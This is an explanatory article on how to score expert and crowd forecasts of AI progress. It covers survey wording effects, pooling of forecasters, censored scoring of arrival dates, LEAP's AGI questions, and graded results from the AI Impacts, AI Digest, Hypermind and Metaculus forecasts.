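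The 2023 survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts assigned respondents at random to one wording or the other and kept each person to it throughout, so the gap can't come from asking two different kinds of people. The median answers that Adamczewski tabulates are far apart:

| Asked for the year | Asked for the probability |
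|---|---|
| 10% by 5 years | 10% by 10 years |
| 50% by 20 years | 30% by 20 years |
| 90% by 50 years | 50% by 40 years |

Grace and colleagues fitted distributions to the survey answers and pooled them. The pooled distribution reached a 50% chance after 17 years for respondents asked to give years, and after 34 years for those asked to give probabilities. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two groups.

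The effect is less consistent for narrower tasks. Levermore compared the answers for ten tasks from the 2016 survey at a ten-year horizon. Asking for a probability instead of a year gave a later forecast for five tasks, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. One of the five was writing a song that reaches the top 40. Respondents gave it a 50% chance within 10 years when asked for the year and a 27.5% chance when asked for the probability.

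The gap between answers to the two question wordings also affects their scores. If high-level machine intelligence exists 20 years after the 2023 survey, the median answer from people asked for a year gets a Brier score of 0.25, and the median answer from people asked for a probability gets 0.49. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.25 and 0.09. One group will look like better forecasters, although the groups differed only in how they were asked. Nobody has established which wording comes closer to what the researchers believe, and many of them may have had no settled belief until they were asked.

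Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, which means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The questions also differed in other ways, since only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the one about occupations came after questions on particular jobs such as truck driving and surgery. The gap was slightly smaller in the next survey, which AI Impacts took in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report,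 gives the new dates as 2042 and 2098.

### Pooling forecasters

An analyst can combine several forecasters' curves in two ways. The first is to average the probabilities they gave each date or value. The second, called quantile averaging, is to average the dates or values at which they reached each probability. The results can look very different.

Suppose two forecasters predict a benchmark score with normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, one centred on 40 and the other on 60. Their 80% intervals run from 34 to 46 and from 54 to 66. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution centred on 50, with the same standard deviation and an 80% interval from 44 to 56. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and an 80% interval from 36 to 64, more than twice as wide, because the forecasters' disagreement now counts as uncertainty.

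Which pool is better calibrated depends on how the results turn out over many such benchmarks. Two possibilities, both with results centred on 50, show how much:

| Share of results inside the 80% interval | Results have standard deviation 11 | Results have standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Either forecaster alone | 30% | 24% |
| Averaged quantiles | 44% | 80% |
| Averaged probabilities | 80% | 99.5% |

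In the first case, both forecasters are badly overconfident, but the average of their probabilities is almost perfectly calibrated. In the second case, the same average is much too wide. A crowd's good coverage is therefore weak evidence that its members are well calibrated, and a study that reports only the pooled forecast can hide its experts' overconfidence.

Averaging probabilities also guarantees that the pool's log score is at least as good as the average of its members' log scores on every question, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. If one member gave zero probability to what happened, the members' average score is minus infinity, but a pool of two scores at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, below the other member alone.

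Arrival dates add another difficulty, because a date can be arbitrarily far away. Among the 2023 respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years. A few enormous answers dominate the mean, so averaging the years isn't useful, but they barely affect the median. The median also gives the same curve whether the analyst takes it over the years or over the probabilities.

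Adamczewski compared the mean of the probabilities, which Grace and colleagues used, with the median. For every milestone he plotted, the median curve started lower, ended higher and was more concentrated than the mean curve. The difference was largest for the automation of all occupations. By 2100, the respondents' curves for that milestone fall into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. By 2500, most are near 100%, but a minority are low enough to keep the mean well below that.

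Adamczewski also considered averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. Forecasts of 1% and 10% pool to 3.2% this way, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% pool to 1.0%, while the ordinary averages are 5.5% and 5.05%. But many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and one such answer fixes the whole pool at that value. Clipping the extreme answers first avoids this, but the result then depends on where the analyst clips. For the two questions about human-level AI, the ordinary average roughly matched the log-odds average when every probability below 10% or above 90% was clipped to those limits. He finds it strange to distrust extreme answers that much in a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% points.

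### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski's own summary of the 2023 survey uses flexible curves and the median. It pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving each question equal weight.

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

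His rerun of the original method puts the 50% date for occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The new curve's 50% date is 26 years later than the commonly quoted 2047, almost entirely because he added the question about occupations. When he kept the questions separate, his methods and the original ones gave very similar 50% dates. Switching from the mean to the median mostly changed the spread. He rates the effect of that switch as high but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He is confident in the flexible curves, though they barely affect the results.

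He pooled the questions because readers tend to pick one. Of seven articles he found that cited either date, six gave only the date for tasks. That is a fair reason to put both in a headline, but the pooled curve is hard to score, so it is better to score the questions separately. Machines might manage every task in one year and every occupation in another, and it would be unclear which year to score a forecast of "all tasks or occupations" against.

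In the reanalysis, the middle half of the respondents' curves runs from a 1% to a 60% chance for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Some of this spread comes from the differences in wording, so it overstates how much the researchers would disagree if they had all answered the same question.

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended Adamczewski's reanalysis to its readers, and Adamczewski wrote that the project planned to use his code for later surveys. In Portfolio's report, the December 2024 results are still separate dates for tasks and occupations. In the forum discussion *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, one commenter criticized the respondents rather than the method. He argued that a 100% chance of full automation by 2103 is too high, and that the people who gave it are probably overconfident, since it would be strange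 to write 100% and mean 90%.

### Scoring the answers themselves

An analyst can skip fitting a curve and score only what the expert said. If the expert gave probabilities for fixed years, each is a forecast of a yes-or-no event, and the analyst can apply the Brier or log score once that year has passed. If the expert gave years for fixed probabilities, they are quantiles, and the analyst can apply the weighted interval score once the milestone has arrived. The expert who said 5, 20 and 60 years would score 12.7 if the milestone arrived after 1 year and 107 if it arrived after 150, whichever family of distributions an analyst might have fitted.

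The stated points don't always fall on the date being scored. Levermore wanted to grade the 2016 answers after 5.5 years, when most of the stated dates were still in the future. Where respondents had given a task a 10% chance within 3 years and 50% within 10, he rounded their forecast down to 10%. A straight line between the two points would have given 24%. He acknowledges that the rounding treats the experts unfairly, and estimates that his shortcuts raised their Brier score by 5% to 10%.

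Scoring the quantiles directly also ignores the probability an expert gave to a very early or very late arrival, although such an arrival still worsens her score. Someone who thinks there is a 9% chance of arrival within 2 years and someone who thinks there is a 0.1% chance can both give quantiles of 5, 20 and 60 years, and they will get the same score whatever happens. To distinguish them, a survey has to include a question about the chance of arrival within 2 years.

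## Scoring an arrival date before the event has happened

A forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive also assigns probabilities to years that have already passed. If someone in 2016 gave a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, an analyst can check that part of her forecast now, but not the part about 2050. Statisticians call a forecast censored when the arrival date is known only to be later than today. Robert Taggart and two colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology adapt the usual scores to this situation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They developed the method for floods and strong winds, which often don't arrive within the period the bureau's forecast covers.

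### Scoring the years that have passed

Let F be the forecaster's cumulative distribution over arrival times, f its density, and τ the time between the forecast and the day of scoring. The censored log score is

ln f(t) if the event arrived at a time t before τ,
ln(1 − F(τ)) if it hasn't arrived.

Until the event happens, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast placed after today. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of arrival by today scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, however she spread the other 70% over the future. This is the weighted log score for extreme outcomes, but with the weight on values below a threshold instead of above it.

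The CRPS can stop at today as well:

∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds.

This score adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will it arrive by year s?" whose year has passed. If the event hasn't happened yet, the answer to each of these questions is no. A forecaster who gave 10% by the end of the first year, 20% by the second and 30% by the third then has Brier scores of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09.

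An analyst can score survey answers given as quantiles without fitting a curve. The analyst replaces the unknown arrival date and every stated year beyond today with today's date, then applies the weighted interval score. The expert who said 5, 20 and 60 years would score 0.33 if ten years passed without the event, because only her first date would have passed. An expert who said 10, 40 and 100 years would score zero, the best possible score.

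A mean arrival date has no such score. Two forecasters can assign the same probability to every date up to today and still have different means because they disagree about later dates. No score based on what an analyst can observe by today could reward each of them for reporting her own mean. Taggart and colleagues prove this even when both means fall before the scoring date.

### When these scores are proper

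Both the censored log score and the cut-off CRPS are strictly proper for the part of the distribution before the cut-off, τ. This follows because "after τ" can be treated as a single outcome. If the forecaster moves all her later probability to τ, and the analyst records every later arrival as τ, the result is an ordinary forecast with an ordinary outcome, so a strictly proper score remains strictly proper. The log version also requires the forecast to have a density. Neither score gives her a reason to report honestly, or to distort, how she spreads her probability over dates after τ.

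The proof assumes a cut-off that doesn't depend on the outcome. If a commentator grades everyone's forecasts on the day a milestone is reached, the event has always happened by the cut-off, and the guarantee no longer holds. Taggart and colleagues show the effect with their five invented forecasters, who predict when each of 10,000 products will fail. The table shows the three with the most information: the honest one, the pessimist who predicts failures too early, and the optimist who predicts them too late.

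| Method of scoring | Honest | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, only products that failed within 4 months (lower is better) | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| Survival CRPS, cut-off at 2 months (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Cut-off CRPS at 6 months (lower is better) | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| Censored log score at 6 months (higher is better) | −0.55 | −0.71 | −0.79 |

If we score only the failures that had already occurred, about 21% of the cases, the forecaster who predicts too early ranks first. Scoring only the events still pending would favour predicting too late, because anyone who gave those events no chance of happening by now would get a perfect score.

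The survival CRPS, which machine-learning researchers proposed for medical data, fails for a subtler reason. It scores the forecast only up to the cut-off if the event is still pending, but applies the full CRPS, which covers all dates, if the event has happened. Probability placed beyond the cut-off is therefore penalized only if the event happens before the cut-off, and the penalty is larger the later that probability lies. A forecaster gets her best expected score by moving all of it to just after the cut-off, whatever she believes about the distant future.

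Even under a proper score, the ranking of imperfect forecasters can change as time passes. At 6 months, the too-late forecaster has a better cut-off CRPS than an honest forecaster with less information (0.380 against 0.440, where lower is better). At 12 months, the honest forecaster is ahead, with 0.920 against 0.943. An early ranking of AI timeline forecasts could also reverse.

### What ten years of waiting reveals

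Suppose two forecasters each give a milestone a constant chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The first has a median of 10 years, or about a 6.7% chance a year, and the second has a median of 40 years, or about 1.7% a year. With a median of m years, the probability that the milestone hasn't arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m).

The first forecaster had given a 50% chance that the milestone would not arrive within ten years, and the second had given 84%. If it has not arrived by then, their log scores are −0.69 and −0.17. The difference of 0.52 nats corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the second a 63% chance. Ten years without the milestone is therefore only weak evidence for a forecast of 40 years over one of 10. The odds in favor of the second forecaster would reach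 20 to one only after about 58 years in total without the milestone.

An arrival is more informative. If the milestone arrives at year 5, the first forecaster scores −3.0 and the second −4.1, a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of the first. Forecasters who expect a late arrival therefore tend to build up a small lead year by year and lose it all at once if the milestone arrives early.

Scoring more milestones helps much more than waiting more years. If the second forecaster's distribution is the true one, her expected lead over ten years is about 0.26 nats per milestone, so a dozen unrelated milestones would on average bring the odds to 20 to one. But AI milestones are closely related, since a single new system can reach several of them together, so more than a dozen would be needed.

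### The probability of "never"

Some forecasters think a milestone may never arrive, so their cumulative distributions level off below 100%. If the event does arrive, the ordinary CRPS gives them an infinite penalty. When a curve levels off at 80%, for example, every later year adds 0.2², or 0.04. Stopping the calculation at a fixed cut-off date keeps the penalty finite, but it treats "never" as part of "after the cut-off". Someone who expects the event just after the cut-off therefore gets the same score as someone who thinks it impossible.

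The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, handles the possibility of "never" by asking two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the April and May 2026 wave. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

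Multiplying the experts' two answers gives their overall chances:

| AGI by the end of | If it comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts therefore give AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by their median date of 2050. If the overall chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057. An analyst who forgot the first question would also score the forecast too harshly if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2065. The overall forecast would get a log score of ln 0.4, or −0.92, while the second answer alone would get ln 0.25, or −1.39.

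The 40% is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two sets of answers. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 100%, 80% and 20% that AGI arrives before 2100, and probabilities of 20%, 50% and 100% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives probabilities of 20%, 40% and 20% for AGI by 2050, and the median of these is 20%. This second method is the sound one.

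### Deciding whether the event has happened

Scoring also requires agreement on whether the event has occurred, and AGI has no settled definition. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 post defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. A footnote instead defines AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, with no limit on cost. A system could meet the first definition years before it meets the second.

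Other forecasters use different tests. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), describes two popular Metaculus questions on "general AI". The easier one requires a system to pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires it to answer questions on any subject at an expert level, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the system to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. A date for one of these systems is not a forecast for the other, and grading it against LEAP's definition would raise or lower the forecaster's score because the definitions differ, not because of how well she predicted.

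LEAP's answer is to let its panel vote. This gives the question a definite result even if some people go on disputing it. But panelists then have to forecast the voters as well as the technology. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), works out the effect for a vote on whether AI progress has been rapid. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks a majority of the panel would recognise it with 90% probability, and would wrongly declare it with 20% probability if it hadn't happened. Her probability of a "rapid" vote should be

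0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2,

or 36%. With a 10% chance of error in either direction, it would be 28%. The same reasoning applies to the AGI question, so 80% is the experts' probability of a vote and may differ from their probability of AGI itself.

### When a share of votes became a probability

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute in November 2025, soon after the Forecasting Research Institute published its first report. The question described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each as the best match for reality. In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert expected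 28% of panelists to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid". The institute reported these percentages as the probabilities of the two scenarios.

Yarrow Bouchard objected in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that an expected share of votes is different from a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. Likewise, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

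The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. If the forecaster in the previous example expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% when it isn't, her expected share is again 36%, which is her best answer under squared error, the rule the institute uses. Under absolute error, she should report the median of her distribution, 20%. Neither number is her 23% probability of rapid progress. Her expected share would equal that probability if she expected every panelist to judge correctly, or if she expected the errors in each direction to cancel out. The best share forecast under squared error does equal the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will vote for the scenario, but few readers would have interpreted the 23% that way.

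Nobody can recover the experts' true probabilities from these answers, because nobody knows which question they thought they were answering. The scenarios and instructions filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. titotal expects that many others misread it too.

The institute corrected the wording, and the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, according to an update that Bouchard posted on 2 December 2025. Its researchers defended the question, saying that they wanted to measure accuracy and that a direct question about whether progress will be "rapid" has no agreed answer to score. One of them, Ezra Karger, also said that the criticism had no large effect on the report's results because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. titotal accepts both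 points but would first ask panelists for their own probabilities, then add questions about the vote that the institute can score. That seems the better design because it separates the experts' beliefs about AI from their beliefs about each other.

The dispute also showed how much the voters may disagree in 2030. One of the report's authors said that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario, while Bouchard put the chance of that scenario's capabilities arriving by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%. Bouchard also complained that the question offered no slower scenario, which might have pushed respondents toward faster progress. The author replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too. If informed people disagree this much about whether a description fits current systems, a narrow majority for or against AGI could depend on who is on the panel that year.

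### The milestones that analysts have graded

Analysts can score forecasts about narrow tasks sooner. Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded the median forecasts for 32 tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore took the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey and checked in February 2023, a year after that date, whether anyone had publicly done the task. He judged that 10 of the 32 had been done, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, compared with the 9 or so that the experts had expected.

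Their Brier score was 0.21. Levermore first reported 0.19, which still appears in some copies of his post, but revised it after readers persuaded him to change two verdicts, about beating the best players of the video game *StarCraft* and about explaining a computer's moves in a game. He also tested whether the experts had been too early or too late overall. Their score would have been 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times as close. Those gaps depend on how he scored the shifted dates, because applying the rounding rule he describes to his published table gives the same 0.21 but only 0.24 and 0.25 for the two shifts.

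A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% every time. But someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The experts were about right on the total and showed little ability to tell which tasks would come first.

Levermore's rounding doesn't explain this result. It turned 24 of the 32 forecasts into 10%, and six of those 24 tasks were achieved. With straight lines drawn between the stated points instead, the experts' forecasts still imply about 9 successes, and their Brier score is slightly worse at 0.22.

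The verdicts are uncertain. Experts had given AI a 90% chance of beating the best humans at Angry Birds within six years. Levermore marked it as a failure, though probably no leading lab had seriously tried. Counting only public achievements makes the experts look too optimistic on tasks like this. Alexander graded the same list in 2023 and counted 11 successes because, unlike Levermore, he accepted that AI could write a good high-school history essay.

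Alexander was impressed at first because, of the median dates he could judge, six were too early and six too late. He became doubtful when he looked at the 2022 repeat of the survey, which asked mostly different researchers the same questions. Nine of its milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 experts expected that milestone in 2027.

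Respondents may have found it odd to see old achievements on the list and assumed that the question meant something harder. That assumption can't excuse their forecasts for the five milestones that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT reached three months after the survey. The median forecasts for those were between 4 and 10 years, which implies only a 2% to 4% chance of arrival within three months if the yearly chance is constant.

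Alexander suspects that many experts give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current year is. On this view, the 2016 experts said "five to ten years" at a time when that happened to be right. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. The two surveys aren't enough to settle whether he is right, because a few language models account for many of the successes in both, but the 2022 survey is a strong reason not to treat the 2016 results as proof of skill.

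The ten-year forecasts from 2016 fell due in 2026, though on Levermore's reading of "feasible" the labs have until 2027. No grading later than the two from 2023 appears to have been published. The average Brier score in any new grading will be less informative than it looks, because the median date for 15 of the 32 tasks was exactly ten years away. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the forecasts for those tasks can be judged only by the share of tasks that succeeded. The nine tasks that the experts gave at least a 90% chance within ten years will be a harder test. Levermore had marked four of them as done by February 2023. The other five were phone banking, laundry, *StarCraft*, Angry Birds and learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and each one that still fails will score at least 0.81, where lower is better.

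## How distributions over AI benchmarks and revenue have scored

Most of the AI distributions that anyone has scored come from questions about a benchmark score or a company's revenue on a fixed date, because the answers are known soon after that date. The largest recent set comes from AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public. In late 2024 its staff invited readers to forecast the state of AI on 31 December 2025.

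### Close on benchmarks, low on revenue

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey that 421 people took between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They could skip any question, and for each quantity they gave a best guess and could add an 80% interval. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers and found that 73% of the respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave that a 50% chance by 2047.

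| Quantity | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
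| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% of 111 |

On RE-Bench, a strong solution written by a human engineer scores 1. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue times twelve. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. The coverage of 85.8% may refer to either figure.

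The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it combined two groups whose own medians were both wrong. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. The median of the people who had already answered was about 30 points too low, and the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The later group had started from OpenAI's own measurement of o3, but Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, measured o3 at no more than 18.7%.

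The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Several argued that AI companies were training their models specifically for it and that scores usually rise quickly to a benchmark's ceiling, which they put near 90% for this one. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and the shortfall slightly puzzling, since it believed that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. An audit that OpenAI reported in February 2026 makes the shortfall less puzzling. It covered 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models often failed, and OpenAI judged that at least 59.4% of those 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The forecasters may therefore have judged the models correctly but overestimated the highest score the benchmark allowed.

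Starting values that were too low partly explain two other misses. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. For revenue, they used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined starting revenue was about $6.4 billion, not $4.7 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, so underestimating growth caused more of the error than the low starting value did.

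The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for an increase from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same increase in models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for an increase from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened, which gives the medians an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The third result is disputable, because OpenAI had redefined the category in April 2025 and Binksmith and colleagues had therefore expected to leave that question unresolved. Without that question, the average is 0.14.

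### How much 906 intervals can show

Across the seven questions, 702 of 906 intervals (77.5%) contained the outcome. Coverage was 81% on the five benchmarks and 65% on the other two questions. Because there were only seven outcomes, these totals are limited evidence of good calibration on benchmarks and slight overconfidence overall.

Everyone who answered the revenue question was scored against the same outcome, so if the companies had earned $20 billion instead of $30.4 billion, many of the misses would have become hits together. If the 906 intervals were independent tests of perfectly calibrated people, coverage on a single question would typically differ from 80% by 3 or 4 points. It ranged from 58% to 87%. Treating the seven questions as the sample gives an average coverage of 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 87%, which is consistent with both serious overconfidence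 and mild underconfidence. Even treating the questions as seven independent ones overstates the evidence, because scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together.

The intervals were also optional, and only about 37% of the answers included a valid one. People who gave intervals may have been more careful than the rest, or more used to thinking in probabilities, so coverage for the whole group could be quite different. The 87% coverage on SWE-bench Verified could come from well-judged intervals or from needlessly wide ones.

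AI Digest also ranked the forecasters. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how each question resolved, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. A forecaster's date for human-level AI revealed little about how well she would predict the next year's benchmarks. On the benchmark questions, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 and people who expected it later averaged 0.059, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

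The overall ranking is unfair to people who answered early, because they had less information than those who answered later. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before the o3 announcement. His colleague Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall and 8th of the 275 who answered after it.

### The jump on MATH

Forecasters had done much worse in an earlier contest. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks for 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each benchmark.

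For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. The result was 50.3%, about what the same forecasters had expected for 2025. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the combined distributions. The other two benchmarks tested recognising actions in video and resisting deliberately misleading images. The video score was above the forecast and the image score was below it, but the forecasters had given both results a reasonable probability density.

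The MATH result depended on a coincidence. Before June 30 the best score was about 7%, and the paper reporting 50.3% for a new model, Minerva, came out that day. If it had come out a day later, the same distribution would have looked slightly too optimistic. Still, Steinhardt's forecasters had failed to allow for a jump of that size at any time in the preceding ten months.

A rival explanation is that Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, so a narrow forecast might not reflect a forecaster's real belief. Lifland, who had entered the contest, reached this limit on MMLU. He thought it 40% likely that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if the interface had been less restrictive. He hadn't reached the limit on MATH, and he thought it 90% likely that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even if he could have drawn any curve.

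Arithmetic also suggests that the limit wasn't the whole problem on MATH. A normal distribution centred on 12.7% needs a standard deviation of about 23 points to put 50.3% at its 95th percentile. That curve would put 40% of its probability below 6.9%, which was impossible because 6.9% was already the record when the contest opened. To avoid this, a forecaster needed a distribution with a long upper tail, a higher centre, or both.

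Steinhardt also paid a forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 result on MATH. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. The software they used put no limit on the distribution, so a cap on its width can't explain this.

The 2023 forecasts did better, except for Hypermind's on MMLU. In July 2022, just after the Minerva result, Steinhardt published his distributions for June 2023. The MATH score rose to 69.6%, his 41st percentile, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar and, by his assessment, slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than either and could have read Steinhardt's post, in which he called their MMLU forecast too low. Their MATH distribution was narrower than his and contained the result, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range they expected.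 Over the two rounds, three of Hypermind's four forecasts for MATH and MMLU missed by a wide margin.

Steinhardt made these comparisons by looking at where the results fell rather than by computing a proper score, which would have added little with two outcomes a year. He also noticed that specialists who had underestimated progress in casual conversation did well when they wrote down probabilities with a small reward attached. He suggested that some of the difference comes from effort and some from selection, since experts who volunteer a forecast may be better than those who don't.

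### Errors that cancel in the average

Metaculus provides many more outcomes, along with proper scores for its forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed a prize tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto scored the site's combined forecast as it stood when each question closed.

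The average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on Metaculus. A flat distribution over the question's range scores zero. If the logarithm is natural, an average of 0.70 means that the crowd typically gave the outcome about twice the density that the flat distribution did, and 2.17 means almost nine times. If it is base 2, the ratios are 1.6 and 4.5. The crowd beat the flat distribution on about 70% of the questions.

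The gap between 0.70 and 2.17 may have arisen because AI questions had tighter ranges, were harder, or attracted less careful forecasts, so it doesn't prove that forecasters understand AI worse than other subjects. Prieto raises the last two possibilities but doesn't decide between them. Ranges matter because Metaculus staff or users choose one for each question, and a wide range makes the flat distribution easy to beat. For example, someone who knows only that the answer lies within one particular tenth of the range scores 2.3 in natural logarithms by spreading probability evenly over that tenth.

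Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament for top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on the 11 resolved questions about quantities. Prieto found no bias in those forecasts. Forecasts on the 23 yes-or-no questions showed weak signs of underconfidence. So AI questions don't always produce scores near 0.70, although 11 questions are too few to show much about why the earlier group did better.

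Prieto's more useful finding is that the crowd erred in different directions on different subjects. He looked at the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which each true value fell, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. Across all questions, the percentiles were spread evenly enough to pass a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. But when he sorted the questions by subject, the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers published. It had also slightly overestimated economic measures, though chance could explain that error. The errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so a single test on the whole tournament would have missed them. Rongen and colleagues showed in simulations of experts that the same test is also slow to detect overconfidence.

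The crowd was overconfident in one respect. When its median was too high, the true value was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, the true value should be four times as likely to be between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th. The overestimates were therefore large relative to the stated uncertainty, and Prieto didn't think the biggest misses were close.

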